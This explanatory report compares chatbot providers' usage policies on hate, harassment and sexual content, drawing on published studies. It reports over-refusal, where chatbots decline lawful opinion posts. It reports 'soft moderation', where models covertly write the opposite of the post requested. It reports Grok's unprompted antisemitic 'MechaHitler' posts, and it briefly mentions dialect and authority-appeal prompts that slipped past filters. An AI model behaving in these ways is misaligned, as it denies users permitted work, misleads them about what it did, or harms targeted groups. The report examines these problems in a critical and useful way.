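# What AI chatbot providers prohibit: hate, harassment, sexual content, minors and impersonation

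## What an acceptable-use policy is and how it governs a chatbot

An acceptable-use policy is a set of binding rules on what people may not do with a service. Libraries, schools, employers and web hosts wrote such policies long before chatbots existed, and some public libraries with 3D printers forbid patrons to print untraceable guns or swastikas. An AI chatbot can produce text on nearly any subject, and often pictures and speech too, so its provider (the company that runs it or sells access to the model behind it) has a policy listing what customers may not use it to make or do. Most of these policies prohibit hate, harassment, sexual content, anything that sexualises children and the impersonation of real people, though the wording differs a good deal between companies.

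The policies of eight providers show most of the variety: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), the French company Mistral (Le Chat), the Chinese company DeepSeek, Character.AI (whose users chat with invented characters) and xAI (Grok). The policies have different titles, such as OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the company also calls its Acceptable Use Policy. xAI now issues its rules under another corporate name, as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

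Acceptable-use policies differ from advice in their legal form. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected 30 of these policies and found that developers make the rules binding by writing them into either the terms of service that a customer accepts or the copyright licence for a downloadable model.

### Whom the rules bind

Under Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union*, a consumer accepts both the terms and the usage policy by clicking "I agree" or by using the product.

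An operator, meaning a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, accepts the provider's policy and has to pass it on to its own users. Anthropic defines "users" to include people on its own apps, developers, companies that reach Claude through a cloud service, and the customers of any product with Claude inside. Anthropic also requires an operator's chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but the chatbot doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. Someone chatting with an online shop's assistant may therefore be subject to a provider's rules without ever seeing the provider's name. In November 2026, OpenAI began requiring prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model to power their own features don't need approval.

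Differences between developers' policies complicate the job of cloud companies that resell many models. At the time of Klyman's study, Amazon Web Services carried models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the prohibitions studied.

Anyone can download the weights of some models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on a private machine, where there is no account to suspend. Meta has therefore tied its rules to the licence. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with a promise not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes, and the Llama 3.2 licence makes following the policy a condition of use. How far Meta can enforce these terms is uncertain. Klyman points out that developers have few ways of seeing what people do with a model on their own machines, and that it is unclear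 whether copyright covers trained models. If it doesn't, a copyright licence would have little legal basis. Private companies will probably comply anyway, since they dislike legal risk. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), by contrast, covers the products on the company's own platform but not its open-source models or anything that runs on a customer's or partner's servers.

### Neighbouring documents

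Providers also write a model behaviour policy, which sets out what the chatbot should answer or refuse and usually covers more than the rules for customers. For example, Klyman notes that many developers train their models to be polite but do not stop customers from generating something rude.

A model card accompanies a model on release and describes the intended uses and those the developer considers out of scope, but a customer who ignores it breaks no contract. Although Meta's card for MusicGen, a music generator, advised against making pieces that people would foreseeably find disturbing or offensive, Klyman counted MusicGen among the models without an acceptable-use policy.

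Community standards are a social network's rules for what its members post. An acceptable-use policy applies when a user asks a chatbot for prohibited material, even if nobody else sees it. A person who generates a degrading picture with one company's chatbot and posts it on another company's network can break both companies' rules. Because the policy bans making the material, users can still ask a chatbot to examine it. Klyman notes that a model will rate a hateful post for toxicity on request, though the same policies forbid users to have it write one.

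### One request through the layers

Suppose a user names a colleague and asks a chatbot for twenty messages mocking her weight, to send from an anonymous account.

An acceptable-use policy is first a contract with the user. The user agreed not to harass anyone with the service when opening the account, so the request breaks the contract whether or not the model complies. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six chatbots as they stood on 6 November 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Le Chat and DeepSeek. All six make the user solely responsible for both inputs and outputs. The researchers call this unworkable because the user controls only the prompt, while the company trains the model and adds its own instructions. Their objection is fair when an innocent question produces something vile, but it does little to excuse the person who asked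 for the twenty messages.

Before the request arrives, the provider has already trained the model with such requests in mind. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Klyman quotes, describes reducing the amount of erotic material in the training data and then fine-tuning the model to refuse certain instructions. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare sample answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A model trained this way will probably decline to write the messages, and may offer to help with a complaint to the manager instead.

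A safety classifier is a separate model that works alongside the chatbot. It scores prompts or answers against the prohibited categories and can block an exchange that the chatbot would have allowed. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services mention automated filtering in their terms but give no detail on the methods. The user may finally receive the messages, a refusal, something in between, or a notice that the system has blocked the exchange.

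The provider may then act against the account. Anthropic lists a warning, slower or limited access, suspension and termination. All six sets of terms include suspension and termination as penalties, but Pandit and colleagues found no criteria in any of them for deciding which violations lead to which penalties.

The layers can conflict. Klyman cites experiments in which prompts that used an uncommon dialect or appealed to authority got prohibited answers past the filters. A user who obtains an answer this way is still in breach of the policy. The system can also refuse a request that the provider's rules allow, such as a novelist's request for a scene of schoolyard bullying. This is called over-refusal. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for it, and now warns that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Whether a chatbot answers a request is therefore poor evidence of whether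 the policy allows it, and one has to read the policy to find out.

### The documents and their dates

The policies vary widely in age. OpenAI and Anthropic both put new versions into force in November 2026. Google's is dated 17 December 2024 but appears to be current, since ConductAtlas' tracking page, *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, records a successful capture on 21 October 2026 and still lists that date.

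The evidence on Meta's consumer chatbot is second-hand and comes from The Ledger, a newsletter that follows changes in terms of service. *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported in early 2026 that Meta had cut the list of prohibited activities in its global Meta AI terms from 14 items to 8. All six deleted items matched bans in the European Union's AI Act, such as those on predictive policing and scraping faces from the internet. None concerned hate, sexual content, minors or impersonation. The next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, described four regional versions of the terms and six bans from the same law in the global text, so the deleted items seem to have come back.

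Pandit and colleagues archived DeepSeek's terms in November 2025, and Klyman coded Character.AI's in April 2024. Klyman's coding is more than two and a half years old, so it shows what Character.AI prohibited then and is only a rough guide to its current rules.

| Provider | Document | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies | Effective 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Usage Policy | Effective 12 November 2026 |
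| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| xAI | Acceptable Use Policy | Effective 14 August 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Usage Policy | Effective 28 November 2025 |
| Meta, chatbot | Meta AI Terms of Service | Early 2026, as reported by The Ledger |
| Meta, downloadable model | Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy | Undated |
| DeepSeek | Terms of use | 6 November 2025, archived by Pandit and colleagues |
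| Character.AI | Terms of Service | April 2024, coded by Klyman |

Each of these documents applies alongside others. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, override a customer's main agreement where the two conflict.

### Where a clause draws its line

Every prohibition depends on some fact, which determines how people can apply it. The simplest clauses depend on content. Anthropic heads one of its sections "Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content", and a rule of that kind applies regardless of who is asking or why. Other clauses depend on purpose. Google prohibits impersonating someone without disclosure "in order to deceive", so an imitation may be harmless or a violation depending on what the user means to do with it.

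Consent is a third test. Mistral AI bars intimate images of a person "without the explicit consent of all individuals involved", so whether an image is allowed depends on people who are probably not in the conversation. Some clauses depend on age, such as OpenAI's ban on the sexualisation of "anyone under 18". Some age rules apply to the person in the picture or story, and others apply to the user.

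A classifier can assess content from the words or image alone, but it has to infer purpose from context. It can hardly assess consent, because a photograph looks the same whether or not its subject agreed to the edit. Age is harder to assess than content but easier than consent, since a prompt may state it, hint at it or leave it out. Providers often combine these tests to narrow a ban. OpenAI's rule on likeness (a person's recognisable face, body or voice) applies only when the person has not consented and people might take the result for real, so it probably does not cover an obvious caricature.

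This is also why a crude clause may be easier to apply than one that looks strict. A flat ban on explicit content applies to romance novelists too, but nobody has to investigate their motives to enforce it.

### The exceptions providers reserve

Google keeps the broadest exception. It may set its rules aside for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. As written, the exception covers every item in the policy, including the one on child sexual abuse, where the law would leave Google very little room to use it. Because the policy says only that Google "may" make exceptions, a historian who wants examples of wartime propaganda cannot insist on one, and the policy contains no procedure for requesting one.

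OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and each exception covers only that partner and that use, on those conditions. The one example it develops is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Klyman notes that until January 2024 the policy flatly prohibited "military and warfare" uses, a ban the company reportedly deleted to allow partnerships with militaries.

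Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved users adjusted filters, but it names no equivalent for work on hate speech or sexual content.

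That gap matters to researchers, who have to ask a chatbot for racist abuse to find out whether it will write any. xAI lets members of an official red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and anyone with its written consent circumvent its safeguards. OpenAI lists "unsolicited safety testing" among its prohibited uses. Earlier research that Klyman cites found no comprehensive exemption for researchers at any of seven major developers.

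### How the rules developed

OpenAI publishes a policy changelog that goes back to February 2021. The first entry clarifies that developers may not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Developers had to register their applications and, for a time, wait for OpenAI to review them before launch. The company ended the wait in October 2022. In November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it also dropped registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring after launch. OpenAI merged its rules on applications with its rules on content in February 2023, added guidance for particular services in January 2024, and replaced all of these with a single set of policies for all its products in October 2025.

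By the spring of 2024, enough developers had such policies for a systematic comparison. Klyman took a list of developers of foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and searched each one's terms of service, model licence and linked guidelines for binding restrictions. The search found 30 policies, 12 of them from developers who release their main model's weights. Klyman then went through every policy line by line and listed each distinct use that any of them prohibited, 127 in all. In a second pass, Klyman marked which of the 127 uses each policy named in near-identical language.

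Harassment or abuse appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, tied with misinformation and disinformation as the most common category. Child harm or child sexual abuse material appeared in 21, as did discrimination. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's 46, Meta's 44, Mistral's 38 and that of the search company Perplexity 12.

Nine of the 30 policies did not explicitly ban child abuse material, but all 30 banned illegal content, which includes it. Klyman suggests that the greater attention to misinformation may show some developers responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Another explanation is that most misinformation is lawful, so a company that wants to forbid it has to name it. A policy with more prohibitions is not necessarily stricter. Developers of downloadable models averaged 24.5 prohibitions, against 20 for other developers, and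 one reason Klyman offers is that developers give up little by prohibiting uses they have no means of policing.

Several of these findings are now out of date. In 2024, Klyman listed xAI as a developer without a policy, because it had released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use. xAI's policy of August 2026 covers consumers, developers and businesses. Mistral's bans on sexual material in 2024 covered only prostitution and sexual violence. It has since added non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person, genuine or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Google explicitly named such imagery when it rewrote its policy in December 2024, although in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* it describes the change as simpler language with no new policies.

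The most recent revisions mostly clarify existing rules, and much of the new detail concerns software that acts on its own. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dealt with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* combined scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section and addressed abusive behaviour towards the company's own models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* lists clarifications to its protections for children and teenagers and to its existing limits on using its models to train competitors.

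Meta has taken the opposite approach with its downloadable models. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company released that model on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The new license is simpler for developers, but it also means that someone who downloads Muse Glimmer and runs it at home accepts no list of prohibited uses from Meta. The only remaining barriers to producing the material the Llama policy forbids are the model's training and the law.

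## Hateful and harassing content

Hateful content attacks people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex or disability. Harassment targets a particular person, often through repeated messages, for reasons that may have nothing to do with such a characteristic. A leaflet calling immigrants parasites is hateful even if it names nobody. Repeatedly sending a colleague messages that mock their cooking is harassment. If the messages are racist, they are both hateful and harassing, and a provider could act on them under either heading.

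Threats, defamation, offensive opinions and satire overlap with hate and harassment but raise different problems. A threat announces harm and can be polite. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, so "he stole from the till" may be defamatory, while "he is an idiot" is only an insult. An offensive opinion is a view about a policy, belief or social question that many people find hurtful. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) quotes Facebook's hate-speech rule as covering attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions". Under a rule like that, a user may call a religion absurd but may not call its followers vermin. Satire exaggerates to ridicule and often contains insults and literally untrue statements, so a rule based only on wording will prohibit much of it.

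International law prohibits a narrower range of hate speech than most companies do. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with 173 parties, requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred only when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on applying the treaty, distinguishes between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that may justify a civil or administrative penalty, and speech that is intolerant or uncivil but should carry no legal penalty. It lists six factors for deciding whether speech is criminal: the political context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form, how widely the speech spreads and how likely harm is.

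Most disputes about chatbots concern speech that would carry no legal penalty. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call this "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that is controversial and may cause pain to members of a group but is not intended to harm and does not amount to incitement. They concede that no clear line separates it from "hard-core" hate speech, which dehumanises a group or stirs up hostility towards it.

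### How the clauses differ

| Provider | Hate | Harassment | Protected groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "Hatred or hate speech" | "Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others" | None |
| Anthropic | "Hateful behavior", plus discrimination | Shaming, humiliating, intimidating, bullying or harassing individuals | Eight, after the word "including" |
| OpenAI | "Hate-based violence" | "Threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" | None |
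| xAI | No clause | No general clause, but bans on stalking, doxing and defamation | None |

Google's policy has the broadest wording of these four. It prohibits content that facilitates hatred or hate speech but defines neither term. The next item starts with harassment and ends with "the insulting of others". Read literally, that clause covers insults in comedy, reviews and ordinary quarrels, which few people would call harassment.

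Anthropic covers hate and harassment in separate sections. The section on violence forbids inciting, facilitating or promoting "hateful behavior", a phrase it does not define. A different item in that section bans discriminatory practices and lists the eight protected attributes. A later section on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct covers bullying, along with self-harm and eating disorders. Users may not "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals", whether or not the conduct relates to a protected attribute. Anthropic separately bans coordinating the harassment of a person or group, and identifying anonymous people in order to harass them.

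Anthropic has narrowed two phrases in its policy since mid-2025, when Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) collected the policies of eight providers. Its list of attributes no longer ends with "any other identifying trait". The company also used to forbid content that would "depict support" for people or organisations associated with hateful behaviour. It now forbids providing them with "material support", which fits donating or recruiting much better than writing fiction.

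OpenAI mentions hate only as a motive for violence. A racist essay that threatens nobody and calls for no violence does not clearly fall under any item on its list, although the model may still decline to write it. OpenAI lists harassment without tying it to violence, beside threats and defamation, and defines none of the three. The company is more explicit about the consequences of threatening real violence, and *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking a user's access when OpenAI detects a possible attempt to plan or carry out violence.

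xAI's rules for Grok, which it issues as SpaceXSI, contain neither "hate" nor "harassment". They forbid stalking, doxing (publishing private details such as a home address), defaming people and portraying them "in a false light", which means giving a misleading impression of them. This doesn't permit everything else. The policy also prohibits promoting "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" and generating content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction, so national hate-speech law can apply where the company's own list has nothing.

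Mistral had the most precise clause in the 2025 comparison. Its usage policy banned promoting hate or discrimination on eight grounds, the same as Anthropic's current eight except that Mistral listed "nationality" instead of "national origin". The list was closed, so the policy covered no other traits, but Mistral's terms of service also applied and had a different list that ended in "etc." DeepSeek prohibited "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content, and the last two words cover far more than attacks on protected groups.

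Meta's policy for Llama 3 bans harassing, abusing, threatening or bullying individuals and groups. Its discrimination clause concerns access to things like jobs, credit and housing, so it is aimed more at landlords and employers than at writers. Meta sometimes groups hate with other kinds of harm. The Llama 2 technical report, which Klyman quotes, lists defamation, self-harm, eating disorders and discrimination as examples of "hateful and harmful activities".

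### Five requests

Suppose a novelist writing about Mississippi in 1935 asks a chatbot for a scene in which a sheriff uses a racial slur. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no rule against slurs as such, and writing a racist character is not the same as promoting racism, so the scene probably complies with all three policies. Whether it complies with Google's policy depends on whether a hateful line of dialogue "facilitates" hatred. If it does, the novelist needs Google's discretionary exception for artistic work. DeepSeek's ban on offensive and vulgar content, as written, covers the scene whatever the novelist's purpose. Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, explicitly prohibited "slurs or dehumanizing language" in 2024, a rule that is clearer than Google's but no more permissive of the scene.

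The next request is for an essay arguing that trans women should not compete in women's sport. Anthropic forbids promoting "discriminatory practices" on the basis of gender, among other attributes. Supporters of the essay's position say that separate categories are fair to female athletes, and opponents say that exclusion is discrimination, so a reviewer would have to take a side to apply the clause. Mistral's wording creates the same difficulty. Google prohibits "hate speech" but doesn't define it, so the essay may or may not be covered. OpenAI and xAI have no clause that obviously applies. In 2023, 69 percent of Americans told Gallup that transgender athletes should play only on teams matching their birth gender. An opinion that common can still be harmful, but a ban on writing it down is hard to defend.

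Birthday roasts are hard to judge for a different reason, because everyone at the party wants the insults. Google's clause has no exception for a willing target, so a strict reading would prohibit even a joke about the guest of honor's driving. Anthropic's ban on humiliating individuals could also apply, although bullying normally implies that the victim objects. Jokes about the guest's waistline are riskier, since Anthropic has a separate rule against shaming people for their size or shape. OpenAI's ban on harassment doesn't cover a roast that the target welcomes. xAI's policy would apply only if a joke made a false and damaging claim about the guest that others were likely to believe.

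A harsh poem about a politician targets someone who has not agreed to it but holds public office. None of the four policies has a general exception for criticism of public figures. Anthropic's rule on impersonation protects "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but its rule against humiliating individuals has no such exception. Google's ban on insults covers politicians as well as private individuals, again subject to the artistic exception. Under OpenAI's and xAI's rules, the main risk is defamation, which could arise from a factual claim, such as that a minister took a particular bribe, rather than an opinion, such as that she is a coward. OpenAI also bans political campaigning, so the same poem might break its rules if a rival's campaign commissioned it.

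The last user asks for one more message to a former partner who has stopped replying. In principle this is the easiest case, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all prohibit harassment and xAI prohibits stalking. But none of their policies defines how many unwanted messages count as harassment or stalking. The text may also look harmless. "I saw your car outside the office today" is small talk from a friend but frightening as the fortieth message from someone the recipient has blocked. A chatbot that receives only the latest request has little evidence of harassment unless the user mentions the history.

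### When the chatbot itself is hateful

Rules for users offer little protection when a chatbot produces abuse that nobody asked for. The best-known case involves xAI's Grok, which answers users publicly from its own account on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to anti-white hatred. xAI deleted posts and promised to block hate speech before Grok published it.

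A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it after the posts. In its apology on 12 July, the company blamed a change to other code that supplied instructions to the bot. The change had been active for 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Some of the posts it answered were extremist, and Grok imitated them. xAI said it had deleted the outdated code and redesigned the system.

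This was the second such episode in two months. Greene and Shapiro (2025) recall in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, unprompted, after an earlier change to its system prompt. Both times, xAI responded by changing the software around the model. xAI's rules for users still had no clause on hate in August 2026, but such a clause would not have prevented either episode.

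Meta's internal rulebook for its chatbots, which Reuters obtained in August 2025, banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. Under that exception, the chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but it could not dehumanise them, for example by comparing them to animals. This distinction resembles the one between soft and hard-core hate speech, although many readers would put claims of racial inferiority in the more serious category under either distinction. The rulebook also shows that a provider can have a detailed working definition of hate that its customers never see.

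### What chatbots refuse

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tested five chatbots in January 2024 with 28 prompts on subjects such as abortion, systemic racism, colonialism and trans athletes. Ten prompts asked what arguments people give for a controversial view, and the other 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one side. They avoided anything illegal and included requests for both sides of each dispute. They also tried a sixth chatbot, Cohere's Coral, but left it out of the scores because its answers often argued the opposite of the request or made no sense.

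The five chatbots refused 41 percent of the prompts on average. They supplied arguments 94 percent of the time but wrote only 39 percent of the requested Facebook posts, and Claude 2 wrote none. The refusals were also lopsided. Every chatbot except Claude 2 would write a post in favour of trans women competing in women's tournaments, but none would write one against it.

The researchers scored the chatbots leniently. When they asked Pi for the case against trans women's participation, it used 55 words to present the arguments and 92 to explain why they were wrong, and they still counted the answer as acceptable. ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts, but OpenAI's own moderation service, which checks text against the company's policies, flagged only one.

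The researchers belong to The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates for free expression. They repeated the exercise in April 2025 and found that some models had become more open. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger version between 26 August and 10 September 2025. They gave each of eight models 64 prompts (24 requests for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts), 512 in all. New subjects included the war in Ukraine, the status of Taiwan and the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

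| Provider and model in 2025 | Arguments supplied | Posts written | All prompts | All prompts, 2024 | Overall ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 65.2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% | 60.3% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% | 58.6% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% | 58.4% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – | 57.9% |
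| Mistral, Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – | 31.5% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | – | 21.9% |

The average refusal rate is about 17 percent. The new prompts and the different selection of companies may explain part of the fall since 2024. But Anthropic and Google, which the researchers tested both times, roughly doubled their acceptance rates, and the new prompts alone probably don't explain that. Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs.

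The ranking measures more than refusals. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored each company on 27 questions about its policies, training, transparency, openness and support for users, and the prompt test contributed only 16 of the 66 possible points. Mistral therefore came sixth despite answering 95 percent of the prompts. Grok came first a few weeks after it had praised Hitler, which was possible because the test counts how often a model complies with prompts and does not score what it says unprompted.

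The results also make it hard to attribute refusals to policy wording. Google had one of the vaguest hate clauses, and its model answered 91 percent of the prompts. Anthropic gave users more detail, and its model answered 73 percent. Eight companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the figures suggest that training and filters affect refusals more than the published clause does.

Counting refusals can miss another kind of restriction, in which a chatbot writes the opposite of what the user requested. Greene and Shapiro took 50 headlines from American news sites in June 2025 and had AI models turn them into 264 questions. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side. No model refused any request, even when the question came from a headline that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged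 for harassment. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote the opposite of the requested post 22 percent of the time when asked for the "no" side. All four models did this for some requests for posts denigrating bisexual people.

Greene and Shapiro call this soft moderation and note that users are not told about it. An AI model classified the stance of each answer and agreed with human reviewers 89 percent of the time, so small differences between chatbots may be noise. The gap between GPT-4o's 22 percent and Gemini's 3 percent is less likely to be. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which summarises both 2025 studies, concludes that outright refusals have become rare. That is true of the Greene and Shapiro test but understates refusals by Claude Sonnet 4, which declined 42 percent of the Facebook posts.

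Newer evidence concerns political criticism, so it is mostly relevant to the politician's poem. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models from six providers for protest flyers, satirical limericks and yes-or-no opinions about leaders and governments. It also asked for arguments and limericks in favour of violence against them. The test covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). With five repeats of each prompt, it produced 13,524 usable answers.

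The models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones, although every request came from Australia. They refused more than 90 percent of the violent requests in both groups. The format mattered, as it had in the earlier tests. Most models were less willing to write a flyer, which people might carry at a protest, than a limerick.

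Claude Sonnet 4 wrote flyers criticising Donald Trump and King Charles on all five attempts for each, but refused every time for Xi Jinping, the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it cited a rule against targeting any political figure, "regardless of country", even though it had criticised Trump. The Board could not establish why the model refused, and warns that a model's own explanations are poor evidence of the cause.

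These results are limited because the Board worked in English, bypassed the consumer apps and switched off the cloud companies' extra filters. Its figures for some individual models also conflict, so the averages are safer to rely on. For example, according to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the critical material, but a table lists a 25 percent refusal rate for Taiwan. Most of the models dated from 2025, and only GPT-5.2 had a 2026 date in its version name.

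### Do the clauses violate human-rights standards?

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues argue that the hate clauses fall short of international standards on free expression. Their argument has six steps:

1. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and share ideas of all kinds, including deeply offensive ones.
2. A restriction must pass three tests. Legality requires a clear and public rule. Legitimacy requires one of a few recognised aims, such as protecting other people's rights or public order. Necessity requires the least intrusive measure that works, in proportion to the aim.
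3. UN principles ask businesses to respect human rights, so it is reasonable to judge a company's published policy as one would judge a law.
4. The hate clauses are too vague for users to know what they prohibit, so they fail on legality.
5. The policies do not state which recognised aim the clauses serve, so they fail on legitimacy.
6. The policies do not explain why a milder measure would not work, so they fail on necessity.

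The fourth step has the best support. To test it, the researchers used four questions from a UN special rapporteur on free expression: whom the rule protects, what harm justifies it, what kind of hate it covers, and whether anyone, such as a journalist, is exempt. Seven of the eight companies had a hate clause, but only Mistral identified the protected groups clearly enough. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral gave some detail on the kind of hate, though the researchers admit they marked generously here. None of the seven explained the harm clearly or set out a usable exemption.

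The fifth and sixth steps are weaker. A company that does not state its aim may still have a good one, and the researchers accept that a ban on hate could serve a legitimate interest. On necessity, they passed four of the seven companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for statements outside their policies about reducing needless refusals. The researchers can still fairly complain that the document users agree to does not give the reasons.

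In their 2024 paper, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also objected that companies protect more groups than the treaties require. They measured the policies against the Covenant's rule on incitement and the UN convention on racial discrimination, which together cover nationality, race, ethnicity and religion. This objection is less persuasive, because those treaties list the hatred that states must prohibit, and Article 19 separately allows restrictions that protect the rights of others. A policy limited to the groups in the treaties would not obviously be better, since it would not cover attacks on disabled or gay people.

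Some of the policies have also changed since the researchers collected them in May and June 2025. OpenAI's current reference to "hate-based violence" is much narrower than a ban on hate speech, but it at least specifies the harm. Anthropic has dropped its catch-all ending. Google's text has not changed. In 2026, the complaint about vagueness arguably applies more strongly to harassment, since none of the four providers in the first table defines the term.

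One reply is that a company, unlike a state, cannot imprison anyone, has commercial reasons to avoid offensive output, and has its own freedom of expression. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama concede all of this, and also that human-rights treaties do not legally bind companies. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, makes a related argument in a lawsuit against Character.AI. It wants the courts to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, because otherwise officials could dictate what chatbots say. On that view, a government that forced Google to permit insults would itself threaten free speech.

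Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama answer that users had few alternatives, since every major free chatbot they examined in 2024 had restrictive rules. That answer is somewhat weaker now that Grok has no hate clause and people can run several capable models at home. Their other answer, which has held up better, is that a vague rule makes it easier for officials to pressure a company in private, because the company cannot point to a clear text that settles the matter. The industry does face political pressure. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that Mark Zuckerberg apologised for "too much censorship" at Meta as technology companies moved closer to the Trump administration.

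Another reply is that a social network silences someone when it removes their post, whereas a user can still write and publish what a chatbot refuses to write. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt responds that people increasingly use chatbots to find information, so heavy restrictions narrow the range of views they encounter. This is convincing when a user asks about the arguments against a policy, but less so for the Facebook post, where the user already knows the view and only wants help phrasing it.

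Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also argue that most limits on hate speech should apply when content is published, rather than when a chatbot generates it. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, who asked for it, whereas a post may reach thousands who did not. Two of the Rabat factors, the spread of the speech and the likelihood of harm, therefore count for less with chatbots. They acknowledge that this assumes the model works well enough that only people who ask for such content receive it. The assumption did not hold for Grok's posts in July 2025, because the chatbot published them itself.

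Their conclusion does not apply to harassment. A cruel message can do harm even if only one person reads it, and that person did not ask for it. If the sender uses email or a private chat, there may be no publisher to step in afterwards, so the chatbot's refusal is one of a company's few chances to intervene.

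## Sexual content for adults

Sexually explicit content is text, images or sound that depicts sex acts or is made for sexual gratification. Some content meets only one of these criteria. A novel about a failing marriage may describe intercourse in detail without being meant to arouse anyone, while a fetish story about feet is written only to arouse, although nobody in it undresses. A rule against depicting sex acts therefore covers the novel but not the story, and a rule against content made for sexual gratification covers only the story.

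Much writing about sex is not explicit in either sense. Sex education explains bodies, contraception and consent, and medical information covers symptoms and treatments. Both use anatomical words without trying to arouse. Romance fiction follows a relationship and often doesn't describe sex. In flirtatious role-play, the chatbot speaks as a partner and the user takes part instead of reading. The exchange may not go beyond compliments, but the user can make it explicit with a single message.

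Providers largely agree on prohibiting sexual images of real people who haven't consented and anything that sexualises a child. They differ on whether to allow sexual content involving fictional or consenting adults.

### What each provider prohibits

| Provider | Rule on explicit content about adults | Exception for art |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans sex acts, fetishes, fantasies and "erotic chats" | None |
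| Google | Bans sexually explicit content, such as pornography | Yes, at Google's discretion |
| OpenAI | No clause for users, but the model has instructions not to write erotica | Yes, in the model's instructions |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No clause on fictional adults | Not needed |

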